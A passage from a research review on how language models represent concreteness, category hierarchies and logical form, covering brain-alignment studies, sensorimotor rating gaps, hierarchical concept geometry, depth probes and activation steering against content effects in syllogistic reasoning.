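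- A feature for scenes and locations lowered the predicted response in 156 of the 160 voxels.
- A feature for informal talk about emotions and relationships raised it in 144.
- A feature for people taking part in events also lowered it, but was not a reliable predictor for the Concrete voxels.

A different set of features predicted the Concrete voxels. If the brain had a single scale from abstract to concrete, the same features should predict both groups with opposite signs. The feature for people in events doesn't fit that pattern. The role of emotion is consistent with Kousta and colleagues' proposal that emotional experience matters more for abstract concepts.

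Some of this agreement follows from the choice of voxels. The researchers selected those whose responses followed the abstractness of these 200 sentences, so features related to abstractness were bound to predict them. Which features predicted them is more informative, but a sparse autoencoder is designed to break hidden states into many pieces and might represent one continuous direction as several features. The result therefore doesn't rule out a single direction for concreteness in Gemma.

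### Are the features the same in different people?

The regressions selected many of the same features in all eight participants. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis on two separate halves of the sentences, 11 of the 15 most often selected features were the same in both halves. The selections for individual voxels were much less stable, with an average overlap of 24% for Abstract voxels and 19% for Concrete ones. The features therefore describe each group of voxels better than they describe any single voxel.

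In a broader test across five language regions, the researchers took the features selected for one voxel, kept the sign of each, and used them to predict another voxel. The average noise-corrected score was 0.61 when both voxels belonged to the same person and 0.49 when they belonged to different people. The first 128 features, which the autoencoder had learned as a rough, general summary of the hidden state, predicted the voxels better than the more than 30,000 others combined.

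The researchers found another group of voxels that responded to sentences about people and did not track difficulty or abstractness. In five of the eight participants, they found similar voxels concentrated around the left temporoparietal junction, a region that other studies associate with thinking about other minds. The feature for emotions and relationships raised the response in both these voxels and the Abstract voxels, while the feature for people in events raised it in these voxels but lowered it in the Abstract ones. This suggests that social content and abstractness overlap but are not the same, at least in these participants' brains.

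In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether different kinds of features predict activity in different brain regions. They used three earlier lines of brain research to predict where features for concreteness, events, emotion, social meaning and space should work best. The results for GPT-2 XL matched these predictions with a rank correlation of 0.72. But they predicted the same two regions for concreteness and space, the posterior temporal cortex and the angular gyrus, so a good match can't show that the concreteness features track concreteness rather than space. This is a real concern because the feature for scenes mattered so much in the study by Lepori and colleagues.

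### The gap in sensory and motor knowledge

A model could match people's concreteness ratings without matching their judgements about particular senses and actions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words. The models rated each word on 18 dimensions, such as how pleasant it is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg.

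The benchmark was how well one person agreed with another. The table shows how often there was no evidence that a model agreed with people less well than this, counting each model on each dimension separately.

| Kind of dimension | Comparisons that met the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Other, such as emotion, size and concreteness | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor successes. Its concreteness ratings correlated with people's at 0.93, but in an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), its correlation for the foot and leg was only 0.58. A model can evidently match people's concreteness ratings without matching every judgement that might go into them. Controlling for differences in concreteness between words left the results nearly unchanged, so those differences did not explain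 the gap.

Language may contain less information about movement than about emotion. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe motor experience less often, or that learning about it depends more on having a body.

### Does training on images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. In the 2023 version, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.27 in GPT-3.5 to 0.76 in GPT-4 for visual experience, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for imageability. The correlation for ratings of how pleasant words are was already above 0.90, so it had little room to improve.

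Xu and colleagues then examined whether the dimensions most closely related to vision had improved most. A dimension's correlation with vision in human ratings explained 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26% between PaLM and Gemini. The gains extended to touch, which is related to vision. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many undisclosed ways, so training on images may not have caused the gains.

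Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023), in *Grounded and Well-rounded*, ran a better-controlled experiment with small models that write English captions. The models worked from video, Chinese captions or other English captions, and the researchers compared only groups of models with equal accuracy. Two models given the same kind of input agreed more often than two given different kinds in 88% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers also trained some models on several kinds of input and tested them all on English text, and the figure fell to 52%. Learning from video or Chinese thus had a detectable but very small effect on how the models handled English.

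Poor sensory ratings also don't prove that a model lacks the information. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that GPT-4o mini's ratings of visual experience had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model can process images. After further training on human ratings, its RSA alignment with people across the sensory and motor dimensions rose from 0.192 to 0.724 with English ratings and to 0.577 with Dutch ones.

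Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, training on them also raised alignment on the motor dimensions, from 0.105 to 0.345. The model may already have had some motor information without using it in its ratings, but some of the gain could also arise because sensory and motor ratings are related. Training on the same judgements as questions and answers helped far less, which suggests that the task format matters a great deal.

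### Ratings and free associations

Newer models rate words better, but what they produce without being asked for ratings still differs from what people produce. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated maximum of 0.87. The sensory dimensions were still the weakest in the two Gemma 3 models that the researchers examined more closely.

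The researchers also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, against an estimated maximum of 0.97, and larger models did not reliably correlate better.

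The human answers in this experiment were about German words, which could explain part of the gap, but a second experiment with English data had nearly the same result, 0.37 against 0.92. The models were also much more similar to one another than to people, so a dimension can look very similar in different models without being organised as it is in people.

Chlapanis and colleagues found features in the two Gemma 3 models that correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings on most dimensions. They recorded these features just before the models listed associations, so the models contained information related to the human ratings even though their lists did not resemble people's.

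### Can alignment identify a dimension?

High alignment with concreteness ratings does not show that a model represents degrees of concreteness. Suppose four words have ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a model puts the first two at one point and the last two at another. The model does not distinguish between the words in either pair, but the rank correlation between its distances and the differences in ratings is still 0.85. This could easily happen with real words, since so few are clearly in the middle of the scale.

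RSA also can't identify a direction, because rotating all the hidden states together would change which direction separates *banana* from *justice* but leave every distance the same. An encoding model does have weights, but they describe how to predict a voxel, and the language model may not use the same combination of hidden-state values when it generates text. Alignment is therefore evidence that a model contains information about concreteness and organises it partly as people do, but not that the model uses it.

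Even the label "concreteness" is uncertain when other properties, such as scenery and emotion, vary with it. Researchers could test the label with sentences that differ in concreteness but not in these properties. "She peeled a banana" is concrete and "The proof needs a weaker assumption" is abstract, but neither describes scenery or much emotion. The Abstract voxels should respond more to the sentence about the proof if they track abstractness itself, and similarly to both if they respond only to emotion and the absence of scenery. Researchers could also run the sentences through a language model to check whether its concreteness direction separates them.

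## Do models represent levels in a hierarchy?

The findings so far mostly concern concreteness. For generality, a model might encode which categories contain others, for example that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. It might also encode how general each category is, so that *animal* and *tool* both score as general while *owl* and *hammer* both score as specific. Only a shared score like this would be a generality direction. A model could answer every question about which categories contain others without having one.

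### A narrower concept as a broader one plus a refinement

The best-known account comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns the last step of a model's computation, where the model compares its final hidden state *h* with a stored output vector *g* for each token in its vocabulary:

probability of a token ∝ exp(h · g)

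Unlike hidden states, output vectors are the same in every context.

Park and colleagues begin with what a direction for *animal* ought to do. Pushing the hidden state along it should make words for animals more likely, but it should not change the odds of a bird relative to a mammal. They prove that if such a direction exists, every animal word has the same score along it, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". In this geometry, the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it. Here is an example with three numbers per vector:

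- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- bird = animal + (0, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 0)
- owl = bird + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 1)

If *fish* is (2, −1, 0), then adding (0, −2, 0) to *bird* gives *fish* without changing the first number, which marks both as animals.

This geometry represents which categories contain which, but it has no axis for generality. Each refinement adds length, so the vector for *owl* is longer than the one for *animal*. But the added length lies along directions for birds and owls, whereas for *hammer* it would lie along directions for kinds of tools. Specific words from different domains therefore need not share any coordinate.

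Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 and found that the right angles broadly matched the hierarchy. They did not examine either model's internal layers.

### Would meaningless vectors give the same result?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles arise trivially in spaces with many dimensions. They found the same geometry when they replaced a model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

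A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the only animal words are "owl", "robin", "trout" and "salmon", and each has a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others. These vectors contain no information about which animals are birds. If a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then:

- animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- bird = (½, ½, 0, 0)
- bird − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The dot product of the first and third vectors is 0, so the refinement is at right angles to *animal*. This happens only because the bird words are also animal words. If the parent were an unrelated concept such as *tool*, which also has four words of its own, the cosine would be −0.58. Comparing true parents with randomly chosen ones therefore can't reveal the problem.

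Park and colleagues' procedure partly guards against this by choosing a random 70% of the words separately for each concept, which reduces the overlap. With this sampling, if half of all animal words were bird words, the expected cosine for meaningless vectors would be about −0.24 instead of 0. Nava and Wyart followed this procedure with Gemma 2B in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). The angles were close to 90 degrees for the true vectors but not for vectors shuffled among the words, so overlap between word lists is not the whole explanation.

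The method also depends on whitening, which rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Studies disagree about whether this helps. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening made directions agree less well with human ratings, because it removes real correlations between properties. But in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), features learned from output vectors were meaningful only after whitening. A simulation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) produced nearly perpendicular vectors regardless of how the concepts depended on one another, as long as there were enough dimensions. Right angles are therefore weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts into a hierarchy.

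### Hierarchy from words that occur together

Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry is real but give a simpler reason for it. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. "Tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism", for example. They measured this in English Wikipedia with a score that is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive when they do so more often. The average score fell with the number of steps between the words in WordNet, roughly following

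f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps, 0.05 for three and 0.01 for four.

Word2vec learns vectors whose products approximate these scores, so the curve also predicts how the vectors vary. Nava and Wyart illustrate this with a tree of seven words. *Organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. A principal component gives each word a score, and the components come in order of how much of the overall structure they account for. Applying the fitted curve to this tree gives the following five leading components, each scaled for readability:

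| Component | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

Component 2 separates plants from animals. Components 3 and 4 make finer distinctions, separating flowers from trees and birds from fish. These two components account for equal shares, so real data may mix them. Nava and Wyart prove that the components go from coarse to fine in any full binary tree where the score depends only on distance and falls as distance grows.

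All words at the same depth have the same score on component 1, whichever branch they belong to, and Nava and Wyart prove that this also holds for larger trees. So a signal that depends only on level can arise from word statistics, without any mechanism specific to hierarchy.

### Is this signal a scale of generality?

Component 1 depends only on depth, but it doesn't rank the levels well. *Organism* and *animal* have almost the same score. In a tree with one more level, the fitted curve gives scores of about 0.94, 1, 0.75 and 0.40 from the top level to the bottom, so the most general word no longer has the highest score. The component reflects how many close relatives a word has within the tree. *Animal* has three direct neighbours, *organism* has two and *bird* has one. *Bird* would have more if the tree continued down to *owl*, so its low score is partly due to where the tree stops.

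Component 5 does rank the three levels of the organism tree, with *organism* at one end and the four narrowest categories at the other. It accounts for about 13% of the total, half as much as component 1.

However, both components describe one tree at a time. In the space of word vectors, component 1 of the organism tree is a weighted average of the seven words' vectors, so it roughly represents the topic of living things. Component 5 is roughly the difference between *organism* and the average of its narrowest kinds. The curve predicts scores near 0 for words in distant branches of WordNet, so their vectors would be almost perpendicular. The level axis for organisms would then be almost perpendicular to the level axis for furniture, and a probe fitted to one would not work on the other.

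The theory therefore predicts many local signals of level but no shared direction for generality. But it accounts only for distance in the hierarchy, and text could supply a shared signal in some other way. Rambelli and Bolognesi found that general nouns occur in a wider variety of contexts, which is one possible source of such a signal.

### From word2vec to Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 top words. For each tree, they compared the first *k* components that the theory predicts with the first *k* found in real vectors, using a measure that equals 1 when both sets span the same subspace. Word2vec vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. They also matched better than a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree.

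The output vectors of Gemma 2B matched too. These are not hidden states, so this result doesn't show what the model represents while it processes a sentence. In an appendix, Nava and Wyart also gave single words, such as "Animal", to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and recorded the hidden state in the middle layer. The match was better than for shuffled vectors but "much weaker". They tested only one prompt format and one layer per model, so a better prompt format or layer might give a stronger match.

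They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' test to them. The refinements were again nearly perpendicular to the parent concepts, but with more scatter than in Gemma. The right angles therefore don't require the model to have learned separate controls for *animal* and *bird*. The model may still use this geometry, even if it comes from word statistics.

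### Close in the hierarchy, but which concept is broader?

Word co-occurrence is symmetric. "Owl" occurs near "bird" exactly as often as "bird" occurs near "owl", so you can't tell from co-occurrence alone which word is more general. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) found the same limitation in hidden states.

The study used mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Gangloff had a language model write up to 90 texts about each of 201 concepts. A concept's vector was the average hidden state at the end of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. In four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, these vectors reflected how close two concepts were. Gangloff measured how high texts about one structure scored on another structure's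 vector, where 1 means they scored as high as the second structure's own texts. Texts scored 0.42 on the vector of a broader structure three steps away and 0.26 on one five steps away.

But texts scored no higher on a broader structure than on an unrelated one at the same distance (AUROC 0.49–0.55). A text about fields is also about rings, so texts about a narrower concept should score higher on the broader concept than texts about the broader concept score on the narrower one. This held for only 54–59% of pairs, which was not reliably better than chance. Vectors made by counting words did about as well on all these tests. The right angles that Park and colleagues described did not appear either.

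The hidden states nevertheless contained the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear probe to tell whether statements such as "x is an abelian group" were true, then tested it on structures it had not seen in training. In the hardest false statements, the object belonged to the next broader category but not to the one named. The probe separated these statements from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one, while a probe that only counted words failed.

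Researchers often find a concept's direction by averaging hidden states over texts about a topic, so they can miss a relationship that the model represents. A better way to study generality would be to record the hidden state at the word itself and use prompts that require the model to distinguish neighbouring levels. Gangloff's probe still doesn't measure level, because a model can represent something as a group but not an abelian group without placing either category on a general scale.

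### Does one map work for every domain?

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, come closest to testing whether models represent hierarchy the same way in different domains. They studied hidden states in four Llama and Qwen models, using hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They learned a linear map from the hidden state of a narrower term, such as "Tokyo", to the later hidden state of the broader term above it, "Japan". They then inverted the map to get a direction for each broader term, such as "part of Japan".

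They measured how often the directions identified the right parent, and how often steering made the model prefer a different parent that they had chosen. The test used branches that were absent from training, such as Asia and Africa after training on the other continents. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared separate maps with shared ones:

| Maps | Correct parent | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
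| One for everything | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One per depth, shared across domains | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain, shared across depths | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One for each domain and depth | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Steering in random directions almost never worked (0.001). Sharing maps across depths lowered performance only a little, while sharing them across domains lowered it much more, especially for steering. A map trained on one domain and tested on another often still identified parents fairly well, but steering with it mostly failed. The directions that control the output therefore seem largely specific to each domain, as the co-occurrence theory would predict.

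Sakata and colleagues did find that the clouds of concept vectors from different domains had similar shapes, using a comparison that ignores each cloud's position and orientation. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and unrelated text or random vectors. But clouds with the same shape can still lie in different directions, so this result doesn't show that the domains share an axis either.

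Even the score of 0.66 for a single map is not evidence of a generality direction, because the task was to identify the right parent, not to judge how general a term is. For locations, the relation isn't even generality, since Tokyo is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. There is a similar ambiguity in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that components for relations, such as "capital city", lie in later layers than components for particular countries, and it calls the relation components more abstract, but "capital city" is not a broader category that contains China.

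### Probing depth directly

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, fitted a probe for level itself. They drew small trees with randomly numbered nodes and asked models for the shortest path from one node to another. They then recorded the hidden states at the node numbers in the answer. After reducing each hidden state *x* to its ten main components, they trained two linear probes:

distance between nodes i and j ≈ ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖

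depth of node i ≈ w · xᵢ + b

Here *B* projects onto a subspace of two to five dimensions, and *w* is a single direction. Depth is the number of steps from the top of the tree.

Probes could easily predict distance from the middle and later layers of the largest reasoning model, which has 14 billion parameters and found the exact path 88.5% of the time. The probes also worked better on paths the model got right. The depth probe was much less accurate, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.42 in the best layer of each of the three reasoning models.

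To test whether the model uses this information, Dawes and colleagues removed the five-dimensional distance subspace together with the depth direction. On paths that the 14-billion-parameter model had originally got right, accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main components of its hidden states during reasoning. Removing the six main components at the node numbers lowered accuracy even more. The subspace clearly matters, but this may be because it carries much of the variation at those tokens rather than because it represents hierarchy. Since depth and distance were removed together, the result also doesn't show that the model uses depth.

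The probes had been trained on trees with one or two levels below the top. The researchers then tested them on trees with three or four. The distance probe still worked well. The correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3, although this is not a large fall from 0.37.

### Why distance transfers better than level

Dawes and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the distance between two nodes from those nodes alone, but needs the top of the tree as a reference to work out depth. For example, *dog* and *cat* are two steps apart, through *mammal*, wherever the hierarchy begins. But *dog* is two levels deep if the hierarchy begins at *animal* and three if it begins at *organism*. The specificity scores calculated from WordNet also depend on the starting point.

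The formulas for the two probes point to another reason. Suppose that a new tree shifts all its nodes' hidden states by the same vector *c*. The distance probe is unaffected, because

(xᵢ + c) − (xⱼ + c) = xᵢ − xⱼ

Shifting a tree by c changes the depth probe's output by w · c, so if each tree has a different shift, nodes at the same depth in different trees will get different scores. The same could happen with concepts if each domain had its own shift. A probe could then rank *owl*, *bird* and *animal* correctly among themselves but rank all three incorrectly relative to *hammer*.

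Researchers could avoid this problem by using a level direction only to compare which of two related terms is more general, rather than to give each term an absolute score. The direction would still have to point the same way in every domain, and the results from Sakata and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does.

### Depth in a chain of reasoning

Dawes and colleagues also looked for depth in models' solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. They used a language model to judge which earlier steps each step depended on, and built a graph from these links. With newly fitted probes, the best correlations for depth were 0.49 in the reasoning model and 0.52 in a chat model of the same size, compared with 0.29 and 0.26 for distance. On two kinds of question from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks, the correlation was 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance. Depth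 can therefore be easier to predict than distance when the probe is trained on the same kind of material.

The GSM8K probes may simply be predicting depth from a step's position in the text, because steps that depend on many earlier steps tend to come late in a solution. The researchers compared their probes with ones trained on shuffled labels, which doesn't rule this out. They would also need to compare them with a baseline that uses only the step's number.

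In this experiment, they did remove the depth direction on its own. The reasoning model's accuracy on problems it had originally solved fell by 3.0 percentage points, hardly more than the 2.7 points when they removed a random subspace. The chat model's accuracy fell by 18.4 points, compared with 6.2 for the random subspace. This is some evidence that the chat model needs the depth direction, but it may need it to keep track of its place in the solution.

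These probes measure position in a structure that the model is working through, not how general a concept is. Being higher in a drawn tree does not make node 5 more general than node 2, and the first step of a calculation is not a broader category than the last.

### Checking the level of an answer

A researcher can also study generality through a model's outputs, without finding a direction first. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, take the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers and add them up through a hierarchy such as WordNet:

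value of a concept = its own probability + the probabilities of everything below it

Suppose a model completes "She saw a ___ at the feeder" with "robin" at 0.3, "sparrow" at 0.3, "bird" at 0.2 and "squirrel" at 0.1. No single word has a probability above 0.3, but the words for birds total 0.8, and the words for animals total 0.9. The model's output makes a bird likely but leaves the species uncertain. The answer "bird" is too general if the question calls for a species, but "robin" is too specific if the context doesn't identify one.

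Boggust and colleagues define three measures: how much of a model's confusion disappears one level up the hierarchy, which concepts it confuses, and which parts of the hierarchy it prefers. They worked with three language-model researchers who study whether models answer at the right level of specificity. Their method can cover thousands of words at many levels, while existing tests compared a model's answer with a few acceptable words.

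The method treats outputs as a stand-in for internal representations, so it can't show that a generality direction exists, but it could be a good way to test a proposed one. Steering towards the general end should move probability from "robin" to "bird" and then to "animal", while the total value of *animal* stays about the same. If the total falls, steering has changed the topic as well as the level of generality. A direction that works across domains should also move "hammer" towards "tool" and "Calvinism" towards "religion".

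### Generality or concreteness?

None of these studies has found a generality direction that holds across domains, and none reports a control for concreteness. General nouns tend to be somewhat less concrete, and those at the top of a hierarchy are often harder to picture than those at the bottom. An organism, for example, doesn't have a typical shape the way an owl does. A probe that seemed to rank *owl*, *bird*, *animal* and *organism* by generality could partly be measuring how easy these things are to see and touch.

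The numbered trees avoid this confound because a node's number is unrelated to its level, but they contain no concepts. The results from Sakata and colleagues are weak evidence that the distinction could matter. Research topics, probably the least tangible of their five domains, had the lowest accuracy in all four models, and steering worked for only 12–19% of them. But a research topic can also fit under several parents, which would make the task harder regardless of concreteness.

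A direct test would fit a direction on pairs of tangible things, such as *tree* and *black oak*, and apply it to pairs of intangible ones, such as *religion* and *Calvinism*. The two terms in each pair should have similar concreteness ratings and be about equally common. A generality direction should rank the terms correctly in both kinds of pair, while a concreteness direction should separate the trees from the religions but rank the terms within each pair no better than chance. If directions fitted separately to trees, tools and religions each worked only in its own domain, the model would represent generality locally, without a common scale.

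## Does steering towards abstract representations make reasoning more logical?

Consider two short arguments:

- Everything with fins lives in the desert. Dolphins have fins. Therefore, dolphins live in the desert.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. The second argument is invalid, although its conclusion is true, because an argument of the same form can have true premises and a false conclusion, as in "All flowers need water, cats need water, so cats are flowers."

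Language models often call the first argument invalid and the second valid. This is a content effect, which means judging an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is plausible. People make the same mistake. To avoid it, a model has to judge an argument by its form alone, which requires content independence.

Several groups have tried to make models reason more logically by steering their hidden states. Their aim differs from making a model's words more or less concrete, since an argument about bananas can have the same form as one about justice.

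### Correct judgements and faithful explanations

Getting a model's judgements to follow logical form is a different aim from getting its stated reasoning to reflect how it reached them. An example from Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shows the difference. They asked a model whether "no birds are cows" follows from "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds". It doesn't follow, but the model called the argument valid, explaining that a bird can't be a cow because birds aren't mammals.

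The explanation is bad logic because it relies on the fact that birds aren't mammals, which the premises don't state. It may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A model that outputs only "valid" or "invalid" could be right every time without explaining anything. The steering experiments below measure whether judgements are correct, so they are not evidence that steering makes explanations more faithful.

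### Why do models confuse validity with plausibility?

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause in hidden states. They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories through words like "all", "some" and "no". Half had true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". Qwen2.5-32B judged the following shares correctly:

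| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Plausibility made a difference of 39 percentage points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones, an average content effect of 35 points. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, reduced the average effect to about 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, it reduced the effect from 21 points to about 1.

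The researchers then calculated two DiffMean directions, one between arguments the model called valid and invalid (the validity direction) and one between statements it called true and false (the plausibility direction). In these two models, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.5 to 0.6. The validity direction had cosines of only −0.17 to 0.13 with directions for two other judgements, such as whether a request is harmful. Adding the plausibility direction in late layers could flip the model's judgement of validity, and adding the validity direction could flip its judgement of plausibility. Across models and prompts, content effects were larger where the two directions were more similar.

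The method may have produced part of this relationship, because the researchers sorted arguments by the model's answers, not by their actual validity. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, about 68% of those that Qwen2.5-32B called valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. So when a model has a large content effect, its validity direction also captures some plausibility. This can't be the whole explanation, since the directions were about as similar with chain-of-thought prompting, when the content effect had nearly disappeared. Both directions may also partly represent approval, since "valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts. Comparing them with a direction for judging sentences grammatical would help test this.

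Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the content effect by steering. They added 1.5 times the DiffMean vector pointing from the task of judging plausibility to that of judging validity. At the best layer, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 35 points to 7, although accuracy hardly changed (from 81.6% to 82.2%). In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21 points to 4 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The vector is the same for every argument, so it contains no information about whether a particular argument is valid.

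### Steering with a predicted answer

An earlier method makes more use of the correct answers. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used DiffMean to find a vector from arguments a model misjudged to arguments it judged correctly. Adding this vector should improve the model's reasoning.

Steering helped most of the tested models. The largest relative gain was in Llama 3.2 1B, where accuracy rose from 58% to 74% and the content effect fell from 44 points to 6. But the best steering strength for this model was negative, which means that steering pushed its hidden states away from the correct examples and towards the mistakes. The best strength was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt.

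Valentino and colleagues found that negative steering strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths on invalid ones. This is hard to explain if the vector represents good reasoning, but makes more sense if it mainly shifts the answer between "valid" and "invalid". A model that answers "invalid" too often would become more accurate if pushed towards "valid". The push would also lower their measure of the content effect, even if plausibility affected the model's answers as much as before, because half of that measure is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

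Fixed steering did not help two of the models when their prompts contained no examples. For these models, the researchers chose the steering direction separately for each argument. One version, K-CAST, finds the training arguments whose hidden states are closest to the new one, checks whether most of them are valid, and steers towards that answer. With K-CAST, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and its content effect fell from 17.5 to 4 points. However, K-CAST predicts the answer before it steers, so the results may have improved only because that prediction is usually right.

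If steering improved reasoning in general, it would also help with other logical tasks, but the fixed vectors had mixed effects on ProntoQA, a set of deductions with many premises. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B.

### How Abstractors work

Maraia and colleagues propose a method that seems closer to real abstraction. They steer each argument towards the hidden state the model would have if letters replaced the words. The method has five steps:

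1. Pair each syllogism with a version in letters, so that "all flowers need water" becomes "all X need Y".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the last token's hidden state in five or six neighbouring layers.
3. For each of these layers, train a small neural network, called an Abstractor, to turn the hidden state for the words into one for letters.
4. Run a new syllogism through the model once, and use the Abstractors to predict a target hidden state for each layer.
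5. Run the syllogism again, this time blending the targets into the hidden states.

In the second run, the hidden state *h* of token *t* becomes

h′ₜ = (1 − αₜ)hₜ + αₜĥ

where ĥ is the layer's target. The weight αₜ is 0 at the start of the syllogism and rises steadily to its maximum at the last token. If the maximum is 0.5, a token halfway through gets a quarter of its new hidden state from the target, and the last token gets half. Every token in the syllogism receives the same target.

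To evaluate the method, the researchers multiply accuracy by a penalty for being swayed by plausibility:

score = accuracy × (1 − belief gap)

The belief gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. If a model gets 95% right when they agree and 65% when they conflict, with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80% and its belief gap is 30 points. Its score is then 0.80 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.56, or 56 on a scale of 100. A model that judges only by plausibility scores 0, while one that guesses at random scores about 50.

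The table shows the average scores. The researchers trained the Abstractors only on English. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, are French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Languages | Unsteered | Steered | Chain of thought | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 | 72.0 | 95.9 |
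| High-resource | 47.8 | 85.6 | 50.1 | 85.4 |
| Low-resource | 52.0 | 68.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |

Steering has a large effect in English and transfers well to the high-resource languages. The gain in the low-resource languages is smaller, and a score of 68.4 is not very high when guessing would score 50.

Steering does less well against fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights) than the table suggests. Outside English, the fine-tuning averages cover only three of the six models. For those three, steering averages 83.5 in the high-resource languages and 63.8 in the low-resource ones, slightly below fine-tuning in both groups.

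The chain-of-thought baseline may also be too weak. The researchers told models to finish within a few sentences and limited answers to 512 tokens. With these limits, Qwen3-14B scored 83.1 in English. The same model would score about 95 based on the chain-of-thought accuracies that Bertolazzi and colleagues report, although they used a different set of syllogisms.

### Does an Abstractor supply an abstraction or an answer?

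The results show that Abstractors make models judge syllogisms more accurately. It is less clear that they do so by removing content, because their training depends on knowing which arguments are valid. For each argument, an Abstractor learns from two hidden states for letters: h⁺, from an argument with the same validity, and h⁻, from one with the opposite validity. Apart from a term that makes the target the right length, training minimises

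1 − cos(ĥ, h⁺) + 0.75 × max(0, cos(ĥ, h⁻) − 0.2)

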